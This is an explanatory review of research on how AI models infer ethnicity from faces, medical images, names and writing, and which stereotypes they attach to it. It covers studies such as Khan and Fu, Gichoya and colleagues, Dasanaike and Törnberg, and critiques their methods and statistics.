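Khan and Fu used this to test whether the same category names mean the same thing in different datasets. They took four datasets that researchers use to test vision systems for unequal performance (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) and merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian categories so that all four had the same list. They then trained a separate image classifier on each dataset to stand in for the rules that dataset's labellers had used. The table gives the share of faces for which each classifier's prediction matched the recorded label.

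| Classifier trained on | Faces from BFW | Faces from FairFace | Faces from LAOFIW | Faces from RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90% | 64% | 71% | 81% |
| FairFace | 78% | 86% | 78% | 87% |
| LAOFIW | 83% | 64% | 81% | 82% |
| RFW | 90% | 75% | 78% | 93% |

A classifier that does well on its own dataset can fail to match a third of the labels in another dataset that uses the same four category names. The datasets still have a good deal in common, since guessing evenly among four categories would match only about 25 percent of the labels.

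A classifier may fail on another dataset because the annotators there followed different rules, or because its own training data lacked similar faces. BFW, for example, contains only 800 people. To separate the two explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds, trained a classifier on each third, and measured how well the three agreed on faces from the other datasets. They agreed slightly better than the four classifiers trained on whole datasets, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 against 0.55 on FairFace's faces, although each was trained on only a third as much data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode different rules. But the differences are small, and classifiers trained on parts of one dataset share its gaps as well as its rules, so they could also be agreeing on the same mistakes.

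Averaged over the four datasets, agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. To test whether this meant that Black people are easier to classify, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the categories stand for, and ran all four classifiers on them.

| Region | Group the classifiers agreed on more | Group they agreed on less |
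|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

The classifiers often disagreed about how to label Ethiopians, although Ethiopians come from Africa just as Gambians do. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets draw heavily on the United States, where most people of African descent trace their ancestry to West or Central Africa, so that "Black" in these datasets covers a narrower range of faces than the word suggests. The same pattern appears among faces labelled White, where the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond. Blond hair is rare outside northern Europe, so it is a good clue that someone is White, but most White people are not blond.

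With 27 to 49 faces per group, the exact figures could easily change, but the gaps are wide enough that the general pattern probably would not. The pattern affects what accuracy means, because a dataset can have equal numbers of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian faces and still contain very few people who look like many Ethiopians or Sardinians.

The field has moved on since these findings from 2020 and 2021, partly by asking for better records. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, builds on Khan and Fu's result and proposes a form, CIRCSheets, on which developers would record why they chose their categories and how people are sorted into them. In her example, a dataset follows Australian usage, in which "Black" includes Aboriginal people, and another team then adopts it for the United States or South Africa without seeing that definition. Mickel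 describes people as "racialized into" categories, meaning that they are sorted into them, whether or not anyone goes on to attribute a character to the group. Her form would let readers tell whose rules a model had learned, but it would not change those rules.

### Models as the observers

The larger change since then is that no annotator sees most of the pictures a model learns from. Vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, each paired with the text that accompanied it on the web. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million such pairs, and researchers have used it to train open versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used models to assign an ethnicity label to everyone in the collection, in order to study how it portrays different groups.

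A detection program first drew boxes around 277 million people, and the team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left just under 200 million. For each of seven groups, they then sampled a million boxes from pictures with a matching caption word, often the name of a country. Next they applied the filter already mentioned, keeping only boxes for which the answers of three multimodal models all matched the caption. They gave each model a multiple-choice question about the person's race, with instructions to choose a race only if cues to it were visible. They took 25,000 of the remaining boxes per group, added 25,000 that all three models had labelled unclear, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. That classifier labelled all 200 million boxes.

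The filter removed most of the candidates. All three models agreed with the caption for 33.5 percent of the crops in the Black pool and 2.7 percent of those in the Latino pool. Some of the losses are harmless, because a caption that mentions Mexico may accompany a picture of a tourist, which should be discarded. Others result from the team's choice of words, which followed a United Nations list of regions and put the Caribbean under Latino. If a caption mentioned Jamaica and the models labelled the person Black, the filter removed the picture from the Latino pool.

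The remaining losses bias the examples towards stereotypes. A Mexican architect, for example, might look European to most strangers. The caption puts his photograph in the Latino pool, but one or more of the models label him "White", so the photograph is discarded. A second Mexican man, whose looks lead all three models to label him Latino, is kept. After this is repeated a million times, the classifier learns what Latinos look like almost entirely from people like the second man. It can then miss people like the architect among the 200 million, and the accuracy test will not reveal this because the test pictures went through the same filter. On those pictures, the classifier was 87 percent accurate overall and found 91 percent of Latinos, which was better than average. Human observers often confuse Latinos with other groups, but the classifier did well because the filter had kept only the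 most typical 2.7 percent.

The team chose this design deliberately. They say they study visual cues commonly associated with a race, whether or not those cues reflect real differences between people, and they aimed for "high agreement with perceived gender and race stereotypes". That is a defensible target for tracing where a model's stereotypes come from, but the same classifier would be a poor tool for counting how many Latinos the collection contains.

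To check the result against people, two annotators labelled 648 of the boxes, chosen so that each of the classifier's labels was represented. The average kappa was 0.638 between annotator and classifier and 0.654 between the two annotators. If chance agreement were 0.15, as in the example above, the annotators would have matched each other on about 71 percent of the boxes and the classifier on about 69 percent. That is a difference of roughly nine pictures, which luck could produce in a sample of this size. So the classifier agrees with a person about as well as another person does. The annotators had most trouble telling White, Latino and Middle Eastern people apart, and East Asian from Southeast Asian people. The team notes that agreement was lower in earlier studies, because its own sample came from boxes that the classifier had already sorted.

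An agreement of 0.638 is good evidence that the classifier reproduces observers, and no evidence of how the people in the pictures identify.

The labels nevertheless allowed the team to compare how often each assigned group appeared in images with captions about crime. They took the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "suspect" or "terrorist". People labelled Middle Eastern made up about three times as large a share of these images as of the whole collection, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as large a share. The share of people labelled White was 22 percent smaller. A caption with the word "arrest" may accompany a picture of the police officer, so the people in these images are not necessarily the ones accused. The result may also be partly circular. The classifier learned "Middle Eastern" partly from pictures whose captions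 name countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and pictures of these countries often reach the web through war reporting. If the classifier came to treat a uniform or a ruined street as a sign of the group, part of the link with crime would come from the labelling. This is plausible because the team saw its gender classifier rely on clothing when a person was mostly hidden, though a threefold difference seems too large for this to explain entirely.

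How often each concept appeared with men or with women in the data also predicted 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias across concepts in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The same analysis for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few concepts appeared often enough with people labelled as anything other than White.

### Skin tone instead of race

Some researchers record skin tone instead of racial categories, since it looks more like a measurement. The best-known early example is the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament, whose makers found race labels too unstable. Three annotators rated each photograph on the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types devised to study sunburn, and a dermatologist settled the final label. The scale's first version covered only White people, and critics say the current version still represents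 dark skin poorly. In 2022 Google released a ten-step alternative, designed with the sociologist Ellis Monk.

Skin tone labels also depend on the observer and the set-up. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, reviewed 50 computer vision papers that had used such labels and found that only nine described the procedure in detail, analysed how uncertain the annotators were and reported the resulting spread of tones. They then ran an experiment with 165 participants. The order of shades on the scale and the type of picture, such as whether it included a face, significantly affected how well annotators agreed and how sure they were. Neither the choice of scale nor the annotators' own skin tone made a significant difference.

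An algorithm can measure skin colour from pixels without annotators. *Automated transcoloration?* (Rejón, 2025) compares one such algorithm, CASCo, with human raters on 3,000 official portraits of members of Mexico's Chamber of Deputies, all taken against a white background in similar light. CASCo finds the face, measures its colour and assigns the nearest shade on a standard palette. Three to seven volunteers, who had all lived in Mexico for at least ten years, rated each portrait on the same palette, and Rejón averaged and rounded their ratings. Transcoloration is the known tendency of observers to see skin as lighter or darker because of hair, clothes, a name or apparent wealth, none of which CASCo takes into account.

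The algorithm and the volunteers chose the same shade for 5.2 percent of the deputies, and Cohen's kappa was 0.015, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Rejón also used measures that give partial credit for near misses, and concludes from them that agreement is high enough to use the algorithm in place of people. His evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The most impressive figure, 0.934, which he reads as a Fleiss' kappa, is the observed agreement with partial credit. Chance alone would have produced 0.912, and the kappa itself is 0.25. Kendall's W was 0.75 out of 1, but with only two raters a W of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.75 corresponds to a moderate rank correlation of 0.49. Gwet's AC2 does reach 0.73, because its formula allows for much less chance agreement. Statisticians dispute which estimate of chance agreement is fairer when most faces fall into a few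 neighbouring shades, as they probably do here.

In these data, the algorithm and the volunteers ranked the deputies in roughly similar order from light to dark but seldom chose the same shade. That agreement could be enough for comparing the average tone of, say, winning and losing candidates, but too little for a claim about any one of them. It also doesn't settle which reading a researcher should use. Someone who studies discrimination needs the shade that employers and voters see, including the influence of the suit and the surname, so for that purpose the volunteers' distortions are part of the data. Rejón's portraits come with no record of how the deputies identify, so the study cannot connect either reading to ethnicity.

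### Labels that people gave themselves

An alternative is to ask the people pictured how they identify, as the LAION-400M team recommends for future image collections. Sony's FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing vision systems for bias, uses labels from the people in the pictures. This requires finding each person and getting an answer, which nobody can do for 200 million strangers on the web. Self-reported labels also change what counts as an error, but a model trained on them would still have only the photograph to go on. It would learn which looks tend to go with which answers, and would still be wrong about people whose answers are unusual for their looks.

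Hospitals hold self-reported race for very large numbers of patients, along with medical images that show almost nothing an observer would use to judge race. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays of the chest, hand and neck, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Models trained on chest X-rays from one hospital system did almost as well on images from another. Radiologists generally believe that race is close to impossible to tell from such images, and they are not trained to do so.

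Gichoya and colleagues then tried, with little success, to find out what the models were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of about 0.55, the pattern of diseases at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body shape together 0.65. Removing the information about bone density left the models at 0.94 or above. The models could still predict race from cropped and degraded images, and the signal appeared to come from every part of the picture. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted the pixels of each shade of grey in almost 300,000 X-rays and gave a model only the counts for each X-ray. It separated Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for models given whole images in a comparable test. Overall brightness, which body build can affect, therefore accounts for some of the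 signal but not most of it.

Unlike the labels on photographs of faces, the label on an X-ray comes from the patient, provided the staff who registered the patients did ask them. No annotator judged the patient's ethnicity from the image, so the model cannot be copying an annotator's opinion. Its prediction for a new patient is still assigned ethnicity, and may contradict what the patient would say, but the model learned to make it from other people's self-identification.

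The data cannot show that the model has found something in the body that corresponds to identity itself. The three large chest X-ray collections record patients as Black, Asian, White or unknown, and most of the smaller sets contain only Black and White patients. In these groups, people's own answers almost always match other people's classifications. A model that had learned how strangers would classify these patients, from whatever trace of ancestry, build or living conditions the image holds, would therefore score almost exactly as well as one that had learned how they identify. To tell the two apart, researchers would need images from people whose answers often differ from strangers' judgements, such as Latinos, American Indians and people of mixed background, with both labels recorded for each person.

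For patients, the more pressing concern is implicit inference. A model built to find pneumonia never outputs a patient's race, but it may still learn to recognise it. Earlier research had found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male ones, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that hidden recognition of race could be part of the reason. Their experiments show that the information is available to a model, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. If one did, the radiologist checking its work would be unlikely to notice, because radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from the image.

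## How do language models infer ethnicity from names and writing?

Analysts were inferring ethnicity from names before language models existed, usually because bank or hospital records listed each person's name and address but not their race. Their standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which regulators have used to check lenders for discrimination. It needs only two census tables and a multiplication, so its mistakes are easy to trace. Language models now make the same inference without the tables. They may also infer ethnicity from the way a person writes, without being asked to.

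### Surname and address

One of the two tables gives the share of each surname's bearers who belong to each group, and covers only surnames that at least 100 people have. The other records where the members of each group live. BISG combines them:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The left side is the probability that a person belongs to a group, given their surname and the area they live in. On the right, the first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in that area. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst calculates the product for every group, then divides each one by the sum of the products to make the results add up to 1.

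*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) states the formula's assumption that surname and place of residence are independent among people of the same group. Under this assumption, a Black Floridian named Washington is exactly as likely to live in a given town as one named Lee.

Suppose that 45 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 55 percent are White, and that an area is home to 0.02 percent of all Black Americans and 0.10 percent of all White Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.45 × 0.0002 = 0.00009 for Black and 0.55 × 0.0010 = 0.00055 for White. These add up to 0.00064, so the probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 0.00009 / 0.00064, or about 14 percent. If the two area shares were swapped, it would be about 80 percent.

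For a stranger with that surname in that area, 14 percent is a reasonable estimate of the probability of being Black. But if an analyst labels each person with the most likely group, everyone with that surname in the area is labelled White, including the one in seven who are Black. Wealthy American neighbourhoods tend to be mostly White, so this error disproportionately affects their minority residents. Chasalow and colleagues applied BISG to Florida's voter register, which records the race that voters report. Labelling each voter with the most likely group overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead underestimated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

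### Asking a language model

Instead of using the tables, Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave language models a voter's full name and county and asked them to choose from a list of ethnic categories. The main test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four groups in each state. Both states ask voters for their race when they register, so the models' labels were scored against self-identified ethnicity, at least as recorded by the box each voter ticked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best of the six models.

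In the abstract, Dasanaike reports up to 84.7 percent accuracy for the language models and 68.2 percent for BISG, but these figures come from different sets of voters. On a sample of 300 Floridians, Gemini scored 84.7 percent and BISG 79.8 percent. On the 10,000 Floridians, Gemini scored 83.8 percent and BISG 68.2 percent. Even the second comparison favors Gemini, because its prompt included first and middle names, while BISG used only the surname. In a revised version from October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) let BISG use all the names, and it reached 78.0 percent.

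The table gives the share of Florida voters in each group whom each method labelled correctly. The last row is calculated from the rows above it for an electorate that is 65 percent White, 18 percent Hispanic, 14 percent Black and 3 percent Asian, which is close to Florida's.

| Florida voters | Gemini 3 Flash, full name | BISG, surname | BISG, full name |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
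| Black | 81.7% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| Balanced sample | 83.8% | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| Realistic electorate | 87.7% | 80.7% | 87.4% |

A balanced sample gives each group a quarter of the weight. That lowers every method's score, since all of them do worse on Black and Asian voters than on White and Hispanic ones. It also widens the gaps between methods, because the methods differ most on Black and Asian voters. In the realistic electorate, Gemini's lead over BISG with surnames falls from almost 16 points to 7, and its lead over BISG with full names almost disappears.

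The balanced figure is still the better guide to how well a method classifies minority voters. In an electorate that is 65 percent White, a program could be right 65 percent of the time by labelling everyone White. With its reasoning setting on high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini came close to doing this, labelling 91 percent of a balanced sample White. It was right about only 33 percent of voters, compared with 73 percent when reasoning was off.

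Balancing the sample also changes how strongly a name indicates a person's ethnicity. When Chasalow and colleagues had a language model list Asian surnames, the list included "Lee", yet most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. "Asian" is a much better guess for a Lee in a sample that is one quarter Asian than on the actual voter register. A score from a balanced sample therefore doesn't measure how often a minority label will be right when the model labels an ordinary list of customers or patients.

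In the October version, Dasanaike ran 35 models on voters from four states. Thirty beat BISG with surnames in every state. At the lowest reasoning setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with full names in every state, and newer models were not reliably better than older ones.

Names supply most of the information. Gemini's accuracy in Florida falls by one point without the county and by almost eight without first and middle names. Dasanaike also checked whether the models might be recalling voter registers from their training data. Gemini's advantage persisted in Alabama and South Carolina, whose registers are never posted publicly, and language models were about as accurate for people who registered after the models' training ended. Training text often puts full names close to ethnic, religious or national terms, so the models probably learned which names go with which groups.

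### Where the errors fall

In North Carolina, Dasanaike found that BISG mislabelled about 40 percent of Black voters in the poorest 5 percent of neighbourhoods and over 65 percent in the richest 5 percent. The error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for every $10,000 of median household income. Gemini's error rate did not rise significantly with income (p = 0.06), but a p-value so close to the usual threshold is weak evidence that there was no rise. The October version makes the more modest claim that using a language model nearly halves the relationship between income and mislabelling for Black voters across three southern states.

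The relationship does not shrink for Hispanic voters. Those with White-sounding names are concentrated in wealthier neighbourhoods, so a method that relies on names repeats the pattern even if it ignores addresses. This concentration also violates BISG's assumption that name and residence are independent within a group.

Language models can infer group membership from names even in countries that publish no tables of surnames by group. Lebanon's voter register records each person's religious sect, and Gemini identified the right one of seven for 64.3 percent of a balanced sample in the January version and 66.5 percent in the revised version. It was right for 97 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but for 34 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. In India, it correctly sorted 129 of 130 members of parliament from reserved seats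 into Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. It was less accurate when choosing among four official caste categories, scoring 74 percent on land records from Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, and 57 percent on village heads in Rajasthan, where they often do not.

Where names do not distinguish ethnic groups, models tend to over-predict the largest one. Gemini classified 0.2 percent of Costa Rican voters as Indigenous, compared with 2.4 percent of the population in the census, probably because many Indigenous people have Spanish names. It estimated the share of Baganda, Uganda's largest group, at almost 25 percent, compared with 16.5 percent in the census. Like BISG, the models count people from minorities as part of the majority when their names do not identify them as minorities. Dasanaike notes that this could disadvantage multiracial people and those who have adopted the majority's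 naming customs. These are also the people whose assigned and self-identified ethnicity most often differ.

### Answers that change with the writer

In all those tests, the researcher asked the model for an ethnicity. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models infer it without being asked. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 chatbots from a public dataset called PRISM, which also records how each person described their ethnicity, gender and age. They added the same question to the end of each conversation and gave the whole text to two models, Llama3 and Qwen3. Because the question was identical for everyone, any difference in answers between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

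The questions covered five applications, all chosen so that the right answer did not depend on who was asking: medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts, and the starting salary to ask for. Except for the salaries, the answers were yes or no. Kearney and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of questions on which answers to one group differed significantly from answers to a reference group. They separately measured bias, a consistent tilt in one direction across all the questions in an application.

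Llama3's answers to Black and White users differed by a statistically significant amount on a little under half of the medical questions. With thousands of conversations behind each question, even very small differences can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal applications, Kearney and colleagues also selected versions of the questions on which the model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

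The consistent tilts were modest:

- **Salary:** both models recommended less to non-White users than to White ones, but the largest gap was just over $400 a year, or 0.4 percent of a $100,000 salary.
- **Medicine:** both were more likely to tell most non-White groups to seek care, and less likely to tell people of mixed ethnicity.
- **Law:** Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users, and people of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. Llama3 showed no ethnic tilt.
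- **Political facts:** Hispanic users got more liberal answers than White users, and Black users more conservative ones.
- **Benefits:** the clearest differences were by gender.

Kearney and colleagues note that the vast majority of Black participants in PRISM come from Africa, so the data cannot separate the effect of being Black from that of being African. How the models' answers differ between Kenyan and British users might have little to do with how they would differ between Black and White residents of Ohio. Some participants may also have stated their ethnicity outright, which the study did not check.

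*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the test with three other models and a second set of conversations from India and the United States. It also found significant but small differences between groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360. In the other applications, the most distant groups received different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. By contrast, the salaries recommended after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

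Most of that variation depended on the topic of the conversation. Recommended salaries were higher after a conversation about luxury travel and lower after one about a tight budget or looking for work. When two users had discussed different topics, Google's Gemma recommended salaries that differed by $1,678 on average if the users belonged to the same group and by $1,681 if they belonged to different groups. When they had discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,494 and $1,508. Belonging to different groups therefore added $3 to the average difference in the first case and $14 in the second.

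Some groups discussed certain topics more than others did. Black participants, for example, talked more often about religion, and White participants about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A group can therefore receive systematically different advice even if the model has inferred nothing about its members' ethnicity. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to guess the participants' ethnicity from their conversations. It scored 68.4 out of 100, below the 73.2 it would have scored by always naming the most common group. So some implicit inference may not involve sorting people by ethnicity.

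*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested three models on 14.8 million prompts that signalled a Black or a White user through a first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement. Changing the cue affected the answers more than changing the group. Black and White versions of the same cue shifted the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), while different cues for the same group agreed much less (0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to do better than White users with one cue and worse with another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports similar reversals on two tasks, between users whose ethnicity came through in conversation and users who stated it. A claim that a model gives Black users worse advice is therefore incomplete without the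 cue used to signal ethnicity.

The models did sometimes sort people by race, though. The same researchers asked each model to name the user's race as Black, White or unknown, then checked whether this guess predicted its advice. It did in seven of the nine combinations, and in those seven the guess had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. The direction of the effect can be surprising. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher when it took the user to be Black rather than White.

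### Holding the information and using it

A model holds information about ethnicity if someone can read it from the model's internal state, and it uses that information if changing the part of that state that encodes it would change the model's answer. A model can therefore hold an association that plays no part in a given reply.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined the internal workings of three small open models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, which each layer updates. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the last layer's numbers which ethnic group a text was about. They then searched the final four layers for units whose output pushes the numbers in the direction the probe had found. They translated each unit's output into words and kept the units whose top words clearly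 matched the group.

Their material included sentences from real hospital notes, some of which named a patient's race and some of which only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. Probes trained on the direct mentions led to words such as "Asian" and "African". Probes trained on the hints led to places, such as Haiti and Nigeria for Black patients and Russia for White patients, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in those notes. No single unit stood for a group. In Llama, for example, one unit responded to Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang, and another to China and Beijing. Some units also reflected how others have historically treated a group, with "segregation" and "slavery" among the top words for Black patients and "colonial" for Native Americans.

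Hu and colleagues then asked each model to pick the patient's race from notes that only hinted at it. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian, while Qwen and Mistral made 36 and 21 errors in total. For each model's most common error, the researchers forced the activity of the units that seemed responsible strongly negative, which made the label those units normally support less likely. This corrected all of Qwen's misclassified cases, three quarters of Mistral's and about 80 percent of Llama's. When the intervention was four times as strong, Qwen answered "Unknown" in 63 percent of cases.

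In Llama, the units tied to places and languages were more active than those tied to explicit group names, but changing the place and language units had less effect on the answer. A researcher who had measured only activity would have picked the wrong units. However, Hu and colleagues only asked the models for an ethnicity, so the models had to use whatever information they held. The researchers did not test whether the same units affect a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation.

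Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested more directly whether a model can lose some of its racial bias and still recognise which group a name suggests. They had Gemma-2-9B match names to racial groups, where the link is real, and occupations to racial groups, where they counted any uneven split as bias. They then broke the model's internal state into thousands of features and switched off those that contributed most to its answers about names. Bias in the occupation task fell by 34 percent, while accuracy in the name task fell by only 2 percent.

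The separation was imperfect. Switching off a different selection of features raised the bias by over 95 percent, and switching off another lowered the model's accuracy on names by 14.5 percent while barely reducing the bias. Even the best selection increased the bias for some occupations, including janitor and carpenter. The result shows that a model can hold ethnic information without using it to the same degree everywhere, but it doesn't give developers a reliable way to reduce the bias.

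### When a model declines to say

Models that avoid naming a user's race when asked can still change their recommendations in response to cues about it. This can happen because training a model to decline certain questions does not necessarily remove the associations that shape its other replies. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compares models' behaviour with their internal representations and concludes that tests of behaviour alone underestimate the demographic associations inside them.

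A model may also refuse to guess because of a conversation's topic. Kimi declined to guess users' demographics in 530 of the 8,011 PRISM conversations, generally those on controversial topics. Nothing suggests that it was unable to infer them in exactly those 530 cases.

Even when a model cooperates, its answer to a question about a user's ethnicity is limited evidence of what it infers. OLMo-2, an open model, never identified a user as Black from African American dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of the other two models in the same experiment. OLMo-2 may react to the grammar without inferring ethnicity, or it may associate the dialect with Black speakers but not say so when asked. Asking the model is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it tests only what the model will say.

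A model that refuses to guess a user's ethnicity hasn't necessarily inferred it. Kimi's poor guesses suggest that ordinary conversations often give a model little to go on, so it may decline because it has no good guess. To find out whether a model has made a hidden inference, researchers have to compare matched conversations, as in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, instead of asking the model directly. Even then, a hint such as a favourite dish changes the subject of the conversation, which could affect the response, so the safest test also intervenes inside the model.

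An unstated inference is harder for a user to dispute than a stated one. A user can correct a chatbot that calls them White, but if its salary advice changes after they mention their church, they have no label to correct.

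## Which stereotypes do models attach to an inferred ethnicity?

To find out what a model associates with an inferred ethnicity, researchers again compare matched versions of a prompt, but ask the model to judge someone's character. This tests attribution, the third of the Ontario commission's four steps. Differences in salary advice can show that a chatbot treats two users differently, but not what it associates with either of them.

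### Names

Social scientists increasingly use language models instead of paid annotators to label texts for qualities such as aggression or competence. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tests whether a name in the text changes the label.

Between January and March 2026, Törnberg gave 19 models 211 short self-introductions. In one, the speaker gives a name and says they enjoy quiet moments at home and that routine suits them. The introductions came in pairs that were identical except for the first name, which was White in one and Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic in the other. The models made 39 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the speaker was intelligent, lazy or hireable, and gave about four million answers in total.

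The table shows the clearest gaps between minority and White names. Each figure is the share of "yes" answers for minority names minus the share for White names, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models. The number in brackets is how many of the 19 models had a gap in the same direction.

| Names | More often judged | Less often judged |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | Hireable +7.6 (19), intelligent +3.8 (17), ambitious +2.4 (18) | Compliant −3.0 (19), self-disciplined −2.6 (18), warm −2.4 (16), angry −2.4 (18) |
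| Asian | Intelligent +4.3 (17), hireable +3.0 (17), creative +2.6 (15) | Sociable −4.0 (18), confident −3.6 (18), a leader −3.2 (17), self-disciplined −3.1 (19) |
| Black | Hireable +3.1 (19), gossipy +1.9 (18), sociable +1.7 (16), aggressive +1.2 (18) | Self-disciplined −6.0 (18), warm −2.3 (18), ambitious −1.9 (15) |
| Hispanic | Intelligent +3.6 (17), assertive +3.1 (17), poor +2.2 (18) | A good communicator −2.8 (17), self-disciplined −2.8 (17), trained in science or technology −2.7 (18) |

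Several of these gaps favour the minority group. The Asian profile resembles what Americans call the bamboo ceiling, the belief that Asian colleagues are clever but unsuited to lead. A favourable stereotype can still disadvantage people. A company that used these labels to find candidates would see slightly more Asian names for analyst jobs but fewer for management jobs.

The gaps are small. In 1,000 introductions, the average model would label about 12 more speakers aggressive if they had Black names. Only 116 of the 2,964 tests (19 models × 39 judgements × four groups) were statistically significant after Törnberg corrected for multiple tests, partly because each test had low statistical power. If the pairs were split equally among the four groups, each test used about 750, too few to distinguish a gap of one or two percentage points from chance in a single model.

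The agreement between models is better evidence. If each model's lean were a coin toss, 18 or more of the 19 would lean the same way less than once in 10,000 tries. But the models learned from much the same web text and were all given the same names, so their agreement could also come from a quirk in the names.

The names have quirks that may affect the results. Törnberg chose them from American voter registration data with an embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers so that related words get similar lists. The chosen names were those closest to phrases such as "Black American community". The Arab list includes Arlene, Shari and Rajesh, which few Arabs would recognise as Arab names. The Black list includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest a speaker's age as much as her ethnicity. Törnberg also compared every group with the same 40 White names, so anything unusual about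 those names would shift the results for all four groups in the same way. This might explain why the models judged every minority group less self-disciplined, including Asians, whom Americans usually stereotype as more self-disciplined. The differences between the groups are therefore more convincing than the results they share.

All 19 models preferred the Arab and Black names on hireability, even though minority names get fewer callbacks when researchers send employers matched applications. Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model how to respond, overcorrected for the best-known form of hiring bias. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models before and after this training. Hispanic names also got no advantage (−0.1 points), though a general correction for minority names should have given them one.

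About half of the 19 were small or budget models, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger ones included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact gaps are already partly out of date.

### Dialect

The best-known evidence on dialect is an older paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers gave models the same statements in standard American English and in African American English, and had the models choose adjectives to describe the speaker. The adjectives were more negative for African American English. The researchers call this racism covert because the models were much more favourable when asked about Black people openly. In made-up cases, the models were also more likely to give speakers of the dialect less prestigious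 jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The most recent model tested was GPT-4.

Törnberg ran a similar comparison on the 19 newer models, using 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of short, angry messages. One version of each pair was in standard English, and the other had the same content with features of African American English added by rule, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't". The table compares the dialect gaps with the gaps for Black names on the same judgements, in percentage points.

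| Judgement | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

All 19 models judged African American English less professional and its speakers less educated and less hireable. They also rated angry messages as angrier when they were written in the dialect. Even models that slightly preferred applicants called Lamont or Tamika were much less willing to hire someone who wrote in African American English. Törnberg thinks this is because auditors can spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" more easily than a penalty for grammar.

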